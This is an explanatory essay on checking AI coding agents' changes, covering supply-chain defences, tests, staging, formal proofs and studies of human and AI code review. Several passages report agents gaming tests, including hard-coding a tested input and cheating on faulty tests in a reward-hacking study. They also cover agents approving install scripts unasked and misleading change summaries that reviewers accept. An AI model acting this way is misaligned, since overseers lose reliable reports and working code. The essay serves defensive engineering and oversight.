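A JavaScript project's `package.json` often gives a range of acceptable versions, so CI could install a newer release of the date package than the one the agent tested. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including indirect ones such as keyv, with a hash (a short fingerprint of its contents). ChainDrop released new versions with correct hashes. A project that installed strictly from an older lockfile would have kept the clean versions, while one that updated its lockfile that day could have recorded an infected one.

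If the payment service uses npm, the agent and the other machines could divide the work like this:

```bash
# In the sandbox: add one exact version that is at least seven days old
npm install --save-exact --min-release-age=7 "$package"

# On laptops and in CI: install only what the lockfile lists
npm ci
```

The first command includes a waiting period, and fairly good evidence supports it. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that researchers discovered the malicious versions of Axios, a library with over 100 million weekly downloads, about three hours after release. The packages in the s1ngularity attack were live for about four hours. Waiting 12 hours before installing a new release would have blocked both attacks. Yet half of the organisations in Datadog's data had used at least one package within a day of its release.

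Dependabot, GitHub's dependency update tool, now waits three days by default before proposing a new release. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. That sample is biased, though, because it excludes malware that nobody has noticed. The package manager pnpm has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, according to the technical blogger Stéphane Robert, while npm's equivalent setting is off by default.

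A waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker who has registered a package name that the AI invented. Datadog also expects attackers to delay their malware as waiting periods become common, and notes that malicious code takes longer to discover if it doesn't run during installation. Sonatype, which sells other tools for checking packages, objects that a delay holds back urgent fixes as well as attacks. In *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, it accepts a short wait only as a fallback.

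Some developers want agents to do the opposite and always take the newest version, because old ones accumulate known flaws. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that enforces this. In 39 of 42 test runs where Claude Opus had picked an outdated version, the tool replaced it with the latest release. On the morning of 4 August, such a tool could have led an agent to a version containing the worm. GitHub compromises by delaying ordinary updates but not security fixes. An agent could follow the same rule, provided it gets its list of fixes from a security database and not from the package's own release notes.

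Turning off install scripts would have stopped the poisoned packages from running at installation. npm 12 made this the default. It was released in July 2026, less than a month before ChainDrop, so many machines were probably still using older versions. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm also stops fetching packages from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows it. Previously, a package from a Git repository could run code even with its scripts turned off, by changing which program npm used as Git.

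Some packages need an install script to compile code written in C, so npm lets a project approve install scripts for individual packages. It saves the approvals in `package.json`, the same file the agent edits to add a dependency. If an installation fails, the agent could approve the script without asking anyone, and the approval would leave the sandbox with the change. The company could have CI reject any new approval that a person had not added. This wouldn't help with the malicious LiteLLM release, which planted files that ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The Vanguard USA reports about 49,000 downloads of the release in under two hours.

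A private mirror gives the company one place to enforce these rules, out of the agent's reach. It can refuse versions that are too new and block a bad one for every machine at once. But Cloudsmith's *Your upstream is not your friend* warns that companies often store packages unchecked and then assume they are safe indefinitely. Cloudsmith sells package storage with such controls. A mirror can also keep serving a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it, unless someone removes the mirror's copy.

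Copilot checks each dependency it adds against GitHub's advisory database for known malware and serious vulnerabilities. The database gained more than 6,500 reports of npm malware in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. A check at 09:40 on 4 August would almost certainly have passed keyv, because the malicious version was only five minutes old. The same check a day later would have had a much better chance of catching it, so it makes sense to repeat the check before the merge and again before each release.

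Signed provenance is a build system's statement of which source code and workflow produced a package. The best-known standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). The poisoned keyv package had genuine, accurate SLSA provenance because the attacker had put the worm into the project's real source code and the project's real workflow had built it. Rebuilding the package from that source would have reproduced the worm.

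Provenance would have been more useful against the copies that spread through stolen npm tokens. The worm published those directly, without provenance, so a company could have refused any version that lacked it if earlier versions of the package had it. Rebuilding from source might also have exposed them, if the worm had altered only the published package and not the source. Neither method would have caught keyv itself, which supplied the first victims.

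npm's owners are also making stolen tokens less useful. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), tokens that skip the second login step will lose the power to publish directly around January 2027. They will still be able to prepare a release, but a person will have to approve it with a second login step before it becomes public. ChainDrop spread through exactly this kind of token.

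None of these defences covers the payment company's build script, which comes from the agent rather than a registry. The company can run the script in a CI job without secrets, then pass the finished files to a second job that has the publishing credentials but runs no code from the project. A malicious script then can't steal the credentials, but it can still change the files it builds, and the second job would publish the altered payment service to customers.

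## What a successful sandbox run says about production

Suppose the payment company's agent has finished the date fix, the tests pass, and the developer's laptop is intact. This is good evidence that the change did no damage in the sandbox, but isolation does little to show whether the new parser will read customers' dates correctly. Isolation can even make a test less informative, because code in the sandbox may lack the network, secrets or live data it will have in the payment service.

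### What 500 clean runs prove

Suppose a fault appears at random in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Each run then has a 0.999 chance of being clean, and the chance that 500 runs in a row are all clean is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

So this fault has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 runs. About 3,000 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

In practice the developer doesn't know the failure rate and has to estimate it from the clean runs. If the rate were 0.6%, 500 runs would all be clean only about 5% of the time, since 0.994^500 ≈ 0.05. After 500 clean runs, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. A quick approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the number of clean runs. If the company handles 200,000 payments a day, a rate of 0.6% would still mean 1,200 faulty payments a day.

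Even this weak guarantee holds only if the test runs are a random sample of what happens in production, and they rarely are. A parser normally returns the same result for the same text, so running one test 500 times proves hardly more than running it once.

Suppose the agent's fix is wrong, and the parser still reads the first number as the month unless it is above 12. It reads 25/12/2026 correctly every time, but misreads the 132 days of that year's 365 where the day is 12 or less and differs from the month. A developer could test 25/12/2026 (Christmas Day) 500 times without seeing the fault, but would have an 89% chance of seeing it by testing five random dates from that year.

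Some faults depend on conditions that a sandbox doesn't have. The parser may fail only on 29 February. The service may use the bank's real address only when the machine's host name marks it as a production server, so no test runs that line. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so a sandbox with a 2 GB memory limit could not have triggered it.

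### Changes that pass their tests and are still wrong

Researchers have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, to measure how often this happens. An agent edits a project's code, and the edit counts as a success if it passes the tests from the developers' fix.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. It used a model to write stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 patches, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

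In one task, the agent had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had incorrect logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones.

Their method shows why tests need to do more than run every line of a change. Tests aimed at lines that earlier tests had missed exposed few additional faults. The researchers did better by having the model write plausible but wrong patches and then adding tests to reject them.

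The stronger tests could also have rejected some correct patches. The researchers found tests that did this in 53 tasks and repaired them before counting. But the true share of wrong patches may be higher than one in five, because the count depends on how thorough the tests are. The tests from an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), rejected only 105 of the same patches.

Benchmark tests can also be so strict that they reject correct solutions. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation because of its own audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken, some because of overly strict tests. Human reviewers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while OpenAI's agents put the figure at 4.1%.

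In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The code came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their 68% acceptance rate for the original human fixes.

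This doesn't mean that half of the changes would have failed in production. Some maintainers objected to the code's style, while others found that a change broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to comments. Newer models might do better.

### Changes that work but are insecure

The gap is wider for security, because ordinary tests check a program's intended behaviour and seldom what an attacker could make it do. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that human programmers had written insecurely and later repaired. An agent has to write each feature again without being told about the flaw. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another whether it is secure.

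SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working features of the agents tested, solving 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. In one task it wrote a password check that gave the right answers but replied faster for some existing accounts than for nonexistent ones, a difference an attacker could use to discover usernames. Telling the agent which type of flaw to avoid raised the secure share only to 15.1%.

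Newer agents do better on an extended version of these tasks, according to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The September results below come from Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (both 2026).

| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
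| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits from low scores. The September scores also exclude solutions that the company judged to come from the model's training data. Even with those included, only 41.3% of Fable 5.1's solutions were secure.

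The researchers chose features where a person had already made a security mistake, so these rates don't apply to ordinary changes and can't be used to conclude that agents write less secure code than people do. They do show that passing the functional tests is poor evidence of security in code such as a password check, and the payment company has a lot of code like that.

### Tests the agent cannot edit

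An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. If the date test uses only 03/04/2026, the agent could add a line that returns 3 April for that exact text. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 7% of agents working alone broke the rules to pass a faulty test, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test every time.

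The company can make cheating harder by judging the change with tests the agent can't alter. Before CI tests the change, the company can replace the agent's copy of the tests with the approved ones from the main branch. The test settings and the command that starts the tests should also come from the main branch, because an altered build script could skip the tests. The agent can still write its own tests, but these shouldn't decide whether the change passes.

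Read-only tests would not stop the agent from adding a special case for 03/04/2026, since it can still read them, so the company also needs some tests that the agent never sees. These tests should run the parser as a separate program, so that the parser's code can't interfere with the program that checks the answers.

### Fuzzing, and a rule for the right answer

A fuzzer generates its own inputs, so it tests cases that nobody thought to write down. It detects crashes easily, but it needs a rule for the right answer to detect a wrong date.

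The date parser has a simple rule. If the test writes a known date in the British style, the parser should return the same date. There are so few dates that the test doesn't even have to choose them at random:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta

# Every day from 2000 to 2099, written the British way
day = date(2000, 1, 1)
while day.year < 2100:
    text = day.strftime("%d/%m/%Y")
    assert parse_date(text, country="GB") == day
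    day += timedelta(days=1)
```

This loop tests 36,525 dates. A parser that reads the month first fails on the second, 2 January 2000. But the loop tests only one date format, and someone had to know that British customers put the day first.

Without such a rule, fuzzing finds few logic bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a comparison of several methods, all using Claude Mythos 5, on 21 known logic bugs in four projects. When the model had only the source code, model-assisted fuzzing found none of the bugs, while an agent reviewing the code found 11. When the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke, fuzzing found one and review found 20.

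The comparison is small, and it may underrate fuzzing if the projects' developers had already run fuzzers and fixed the bugs they found. The score for code review may also be too high, since newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Still, the company would do well to use both a fuzzer and an agent that looks for logic mistakes.

### Staging

A staging environment is a copy of the production system that serves no customers. It is more useful the more closely it resembles production, so the company should give it the same software versions, regional settings and memory limits, and roughly as much data. Staging can also show how the service behaves on future dates. A container shares its host's date, but a virtual machine has its own clock, so the company could set a microVM to 29 February 2028 and run the whole service there.

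The company can also send copies of real requests to the new version while the old one continues to serve customers. The service would compare how the old and new parsers read each date, without making a second payment. For British customers, the results should differ on dates such as 03/04/2026, because that is the purpose of the fix. A difference for an American customer would reveal a new fault. These requests contain customers' data, so the new version needs the same protection as production.

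### Releasing to a few customers first

The next step is a canary release, in which a small share of customers get the change and the system automatically returns to the old version if something goes wrong.

With 200,000 payments a day, a release to 1% of customers covers about 2,000. If a fault affects 1 payment in 1,000, it has an 86% chance of appearing on the first day. Automatic rollback can still miss it, because rollback usually depends on counts of crashes, errors and slow replies. A payment sent on 4 March instead of 3 April produces none of these. The company would need a more specific signal, such as the number of customers who cancel or dispute a payment, and that may take weeks to change.

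Even crashes can be hard to distinguish from ordinary failures. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 already fails for harmless reasons, and the new version doubles that rate. At 2,000 payments a day, the old version would average two failures a day and the new one four. If the system rolled back at four failures in a day, it would catch the fault on only about 57% of days and raise a false alarm on about one in seven days when nothing was wrong. Releasing the new version to more customers makes the fault easier to detect but exposes more of them to it.

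The choice of customers and the timing of the trial also matter. A trial with only American customers would not reveal that the parser misreads British dates, and a trial in November can't show what the service will do on 29 February.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the old code but doesn't reverse what the new code did while it was running, so the company has to prepare for some kinds of harm before the release.

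| Harm | Why the old code doesn't repair it | What the company can do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent on the wrong date | The recipient already has it | Hold unusual payments for a short time |
| Wrong dates saved in the database | The old code reads the same wrong dates | Record which version wrote each entry |
| Deleted records | The old code has nothing to read | Keep backups that the service can't delete |
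| Data saved in a new format | The old code may not understand it | First release a version that reads both formats |
| Stolen keys or customer data | The thief still has a copy | Limit what the service can read and contact |

To limit what the service can read and contact, the company has to keep some confinement after the merge. For example, running the parser in production as a WebAssembly module would protect the customer database even from malware that activated only after a month. The company can also let the payment service contact only its database and its bank, and give each part of the service only the permissions it uses.

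A confined parser can still return the wrong date, so the service needs a check outside the parser. For example, the service could show the customer "4 March 2026", with the month spelled out, and ask for confirmation before scheduling the payment. Most customers who meant 3 April would probably notice. Because this check doesn't depend on the parser being right, it also protects against mistakes in future versions.

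### What a formal proof adds

A test shows that a program behaves properly on the inputs somebody tried, while a formal proof can cover every input that meets its stated conditions. A proof is therefore the strongest evidence a machine can currently provide about code. Writing one used to take experts years, but language models can now do most of the writing.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest example so far, a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, so they had already been tested extensively.

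According to RBC-Ukraine, Claude began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests. It turned each one into a mathematical statement that the library would not crash under given conditions, then wrote a proof of it. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, which covered 239 entry points, the places where a program can call into a library. When Claude found a bug, such as the image decoder's 64 MB bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version.

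The proofs concern the compiled instructions, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate them. But they apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs that include all their libraries in one file, and they assume a simplified model of Linux. If the payment company uses one of these libraries in a multithreaded service on Intel processors, the proof doesn't cover the program it actually runs. Everyone who installs the new versions still benefits from the bug fixes.

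These proofs also concern security properties such as the absence of crashes, and a library can have all of them and still return the wrong answer. A DeepMind project went further, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. People and AI agents first wrote an exact specification of what the encryption code in the messaging app Signal should do. The agents then proved that the compiled code for Arm processors matches the specification, using 5.3 million lines of the proof language Lean.

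Supporters think such proofs could replace much of the work of checking AI-generated code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it doesn't matter if the model writes a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again.

But the checker can't verify that the specification describes what people want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification and the assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but their point also fits a case in Wasmtime, where a proof about part of the compiler failed to rule out a flaw because its model no longer matched the code.

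The date parser is a good candidate for a proof because it is small and needs only text and a country. The specification could require the parser to correctly read any valid date written in the usual style of the customer's country. Unlike the loop above, a proof could cover every country's format at once. But if a British customer's account lists the United States as her country, the parser will still read 03/04/2026 as 4 March, as the specification requires.

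## How much human review can catch

Tests and proofs can enforce only the rules that somebody thought to write down. A reviewer of the payment company's date fix might notice a missing rule, such as what to do when an account lists the wrong country. But agents now write code faster than people can read it, and developers disagree about which changes still need human review.

### Read everything, read by risk, or stop reading

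The strictest view, reflected in GitHub's rules for its Copilot agent, is that a person should review every change before it is merged. One argument for this is accountability, since Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. Review also spreads knowledge. For example, a colleague who has read a date parser can repair it when its author is away.

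Others want people to read only the risky changes. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company does this in a repository that holds many projects. A language model labels each pull request as high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are high risk and always need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, tests, documentation and features that are switched off are low risk, and the system may approve them automatically.

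Meta uses a similar system called RADAR. It relies partly on the Diff Risk Score, a model that, according to Meta (2025), predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that changes RADAR approved were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. It also notes that RADAR approves only changes it has already classed as low risk. The figures are good evidence that Meta can pick out safe changes, but they don't show what a human reviewer would have added.

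The third view is that people can't review code as fast as agents write it, so safety has to come from confinement, automated checks and rollback. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a rule at the software company StrongDM that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People there write specifications and scenarios, and agents write code and test it until it satisfies them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, reports seeing working demonstrations when he visited the three-person team in October 2025, though demonstrations can't show how often such code fails in use.

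### How a Copilot change gets approved

Copilot opens its pull request as a draft. According to GitHub, Copilot can't mark the draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The person who asked for the change can't approve it either, which stops developers from having Copilot write a change and then approving it as if it were a colleague's work. When an automation starts Copilot on a schedule or after an event, GitHub treats the person who set up the automation as the one who asked for the change, so that person can't approve it.

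The ban on approving one's own request matters only if the project requires approvals. Without that requirement, the developer who asked for the date fix could review and merge it alone. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests in a sample of public projects had been examined only by the developer who started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

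A developer reviewing an agent's code is more independent than one reviewing her own, because she didn't write it. But she chose the task and wants it finished, and if she forgot to mention American customers in her request, she may forget them again in the review.

GitHub can enforce who approves a change but not whether that person reads the code. Copilot's changes are easy to trace because it signs each commit (a saved set of edits), names the requester as co-author and links to its session log.

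### Approving single commands

Many agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a shell command. The developer, often in the middle of other work, must judge that one command before seeing the finished change. NVIDIA's red team warns that people get used to these prompts and approve risky actions without reading them.

Anthropic's figures support the warning. Users were already approving about 93% of prompts when its local sandbox reduced the number of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when they have something substantial to judge, though some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than safety.

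Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%.

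The testers were working in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the drop over a session is consistent with habituation and is a good reason to make prompts rare. NVIDIA's team would let the agent edit most files in its project without approval, block the most dangerous actions, and ask a person only about cases nobody anticipated.

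Sandboxes and automatic checks both reduce prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Auto mode, an automatic check, needs less setup but missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. A sandbox with no network access blocks every upload, including those a model would have judged harmless.

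Neither method checks the finished code, and NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxes explicitly leaves inaccurate or manipulated output to the user.

### Whether reviewers find planted flaws

The clearest experiment on human reviewers predates coding agents. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method attackers can break quickly.

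| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a checklist | 46% | 57% |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems helped a lot, but about half of them still missed the logged passwords. The checklist did not help further, and neither did a shorter one written for this change. Several reviewers who were not asked to look for security problems and missed the flaws said they had concentrated on other things, such as readability.

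The participants were volunteers working on unfamiliar code, and more than two-thirds of those who opened the experiment didn't finish it. A team that knows its own service may do better. But the change was short, and the reviewers knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The payment company could apply this result by asking its reviewer a specific question, such as whether this package or build script can send anything out. A reviewer who is asked that is more likely to find a hostile edit than one who is asked generally to look at the date fix.

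Comments from an AI reviewer can also direct attention, but not always to the right place. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 developers, those who started from an AI's review mostly looked at the places it had mentioned, and they didn't find a larger number of serious problems than developers who worked without it. The AI was a 2024 version of ChatGPT, so its comments were probably worse than a current model's. Reviewers may well still focus on the places a newer model mentions, and the company could avoid this by having the person read the change before seeing the AI's comments.

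### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Much of the evidence on real projects comes from *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 GitHub pull requests by coding agents. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied the 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and found no recorded review for 61%. Their counts also allow a fairer comparison between agents and people, limited to projects that had pull requests from both.

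| | Agents, all projects studied | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as human-written ones, so the 61% depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. But about a quarter of the human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

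A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody read the code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests. Codex shows developers the diff before they open a pull request, so some may have read it there without leaving a record on GitHub.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. They warn that the comparison between agents and humans can reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

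*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose management wanted to double output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

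The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, and fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. This gives some support to people who want less human review. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes.

Merge rates are even harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of agents' pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Poor AI comments may explain part of the gap, but people may also have ignored the pull requests they didn't want, leaving only an AI to comment on them.

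### AI reviewers and the mistakes they share

AI reviewers improved quickly in 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on the pull requests that had introduced 1,000 bugs, all found by people in open-source projects. The reviewers weren't told that anything was wrong. In February, the best model named the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time. By July, a newer model reached 71.9%.

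That model also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the merge, which is a strong reason to add an AI reviewer even where people already read every change. On private code from one large company, however, scores dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs depended on code outside the diff. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms. Yang and colleagues still want people involved, with more effort spent on complex changes.

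In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stronger tests and a recheck of the results identified 55 as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no combination of model and effort accepted fewer.

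The models' true performance could be better, because the bug reports for 32 of the 55 wrong changes may not have required what the stronger test checked. Across all settings, the models rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews. An Opus review cost about 9 cents on average, so it is worth having for almost any change. But a team that relied on it alone would have merged nearly half of the wrong changes.

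Using one model to check another may add less protection than it seems to. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. Both will miss a given fault 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they always miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are close to the second case, because they share training data and design. If the payment company's agent wrongly assumes that the month comes first in a date, a reviewer from the same family may make the same assumption unless someone gives it the rule for British dates.

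The evidence suggests that AI models' findings and mistakes overlap heavily but not completely. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers using the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, so a repeat review still found something new. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more errors in common. Using a reviewer model from another company therefore doesn't make its mistakes independent of the first model's.

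Models can also recognise many of their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 pieces of provably vulnerable code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models flagged 70. Because all 89 pieces were vulnerable, the test did not measure how often the models would also flag safe code.

### A million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the most extreme example of the volume problem. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. In May 2026, Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate it into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The work took 11 days, and the merged change added 1,009,272 lines.

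Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. This is an assumption, but it is close to the pace in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an experiment that allowed up to 10 minutes for files averaging 77 lines, or about 460 lines an hour for someone who used all the time. At 400 lines an hour:

535,496 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours for the original code

1,009,272 ÷ 400 ≈ 2,520 hours for the added code

Reading just the added lines would take one person more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Finishing in the same 11 days would take 29 people reading eight hours a day, and few people could read code carefully for that long.

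Sumner read much of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side, but relied mainly on other evidence. Bun's existing test suite was written in TypeScript, so it worked on both versions. On Linux, it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the change only after the suite had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. Two separate copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the diff and were told to assume it was wrong.

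The agents needed firm limits as well as instructions. Early on, some of them ran Git commands that interfered with one another's work, until Sumner changed the instructions to forbid this. He used Linux's control groups to cap memory and processor time for the tests, some of which started about 10,000 processes. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes one kind of check from the finished program, and in one place this also removed a step the program needed. A person comparing the versions line by line could easily have missed the difference. After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing and ran 11 rounds of AI security review.

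The project is good evidence that a team can merge a huge translation without reading all of it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but he lists the faults in detail. The old Bun showed what the new one should do in almost every case, but most changes don't come with such a thorough definition of correct behaviour. The date fix, for example, is meant to change how the parser behaves.

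### What the sandbox can tell the reviewer

A sandbox can help the reviewer as well as protect the machine, because it can record what the code tried to do. The developer who reviews the date fix would want to see:

- **Blocked connections.** A date parser has no reason to contact an unknown server. The reviewer should find out which command tried to.
- **Dependency changes.** The diff may show one new package, while the lockfile lists several more that came with it.
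- **The session log.** If a test failed and the agent then edited the test, the reviewer should read that edit first.
- **Files changed during the run.** A package that altered an editor's settings needs an explanation, even if the agent later restored them.

Software outside the sandbox should record what the code does, since hostile code inside could forge the records. The agent's summary of its change is weaker evidence than these records. Yang and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers accepted misleading descriptions of a change, and a busy person could make the same mistake. Records that show nothing harmful still don't rule out malware that acts later.

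The records also help a company decide how much review a change needs. The table below extends Vercel's two classes to cover the failures that reviewers and sandboxes tend to miss.

| Kind of change | Automatic checks | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Text for people, colours and layout | Build and existing tests | A random sample after the merge |
| Tests only | Run them on the old and new code | Check that nobody weakened a test |
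| Ordinary program logic | Tests hidden from the agent, and an AI review | One person who knows what the code should do |
| A new or updated package | Waiting period, malware check and blocked connections | Confirm the name and the need for it |
| Build scripts, CI and agents' instructions | A run without secrets | Read every line before it runs anywhere with access |
| Payments, logins and deletion of data | All of the above, and a staged release | A second person with a specific fault to look for |
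| A large translation | The old program's full tests, and fuzzing | Read the riskiest parts and a random sample of the rest |

A change that belongs to several classes needs the checks for all of them. The date fix includes program logic, a new package and a build script, and also determines when money moves. A model given only the title "Fix date format" might class it as low risk. Instruction files for agents can also be misclassified because they look like documentation.

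Fixed rules are harder to mislead than a model. On GitHub, a file called `CODEOWNERS` can assign parts of a project to particular teams, and the project can require their approval:

```
# Changes to these files need approval from the team named
/src/payments/       @company/payments
/src/dates/          @company/payments
/scripts/            @company/security
/package.json        @company/security
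/package-lock.json   @company/security
/.github/            @company/security
```

The last line also covers the rules themselves if the company keeps them in the `.github` folder. A model could then look for risky changes elsewhere in the project. It should be able to add a human review but never remove one that these rules require.

### A trial of the three policies

Existing studies can't settle the dispute because nobody assigned the changes to reviewers at random. A company could randomly divide its agents' changes into three groups. People would read every change in the first group, only the high-risk changes in the second, and none in the third. All three groups would have the same sandbox, tests, AI reviewer and staged release. Changes that could cause permanent harm, such as those to payments, would run only in a copy of the service.

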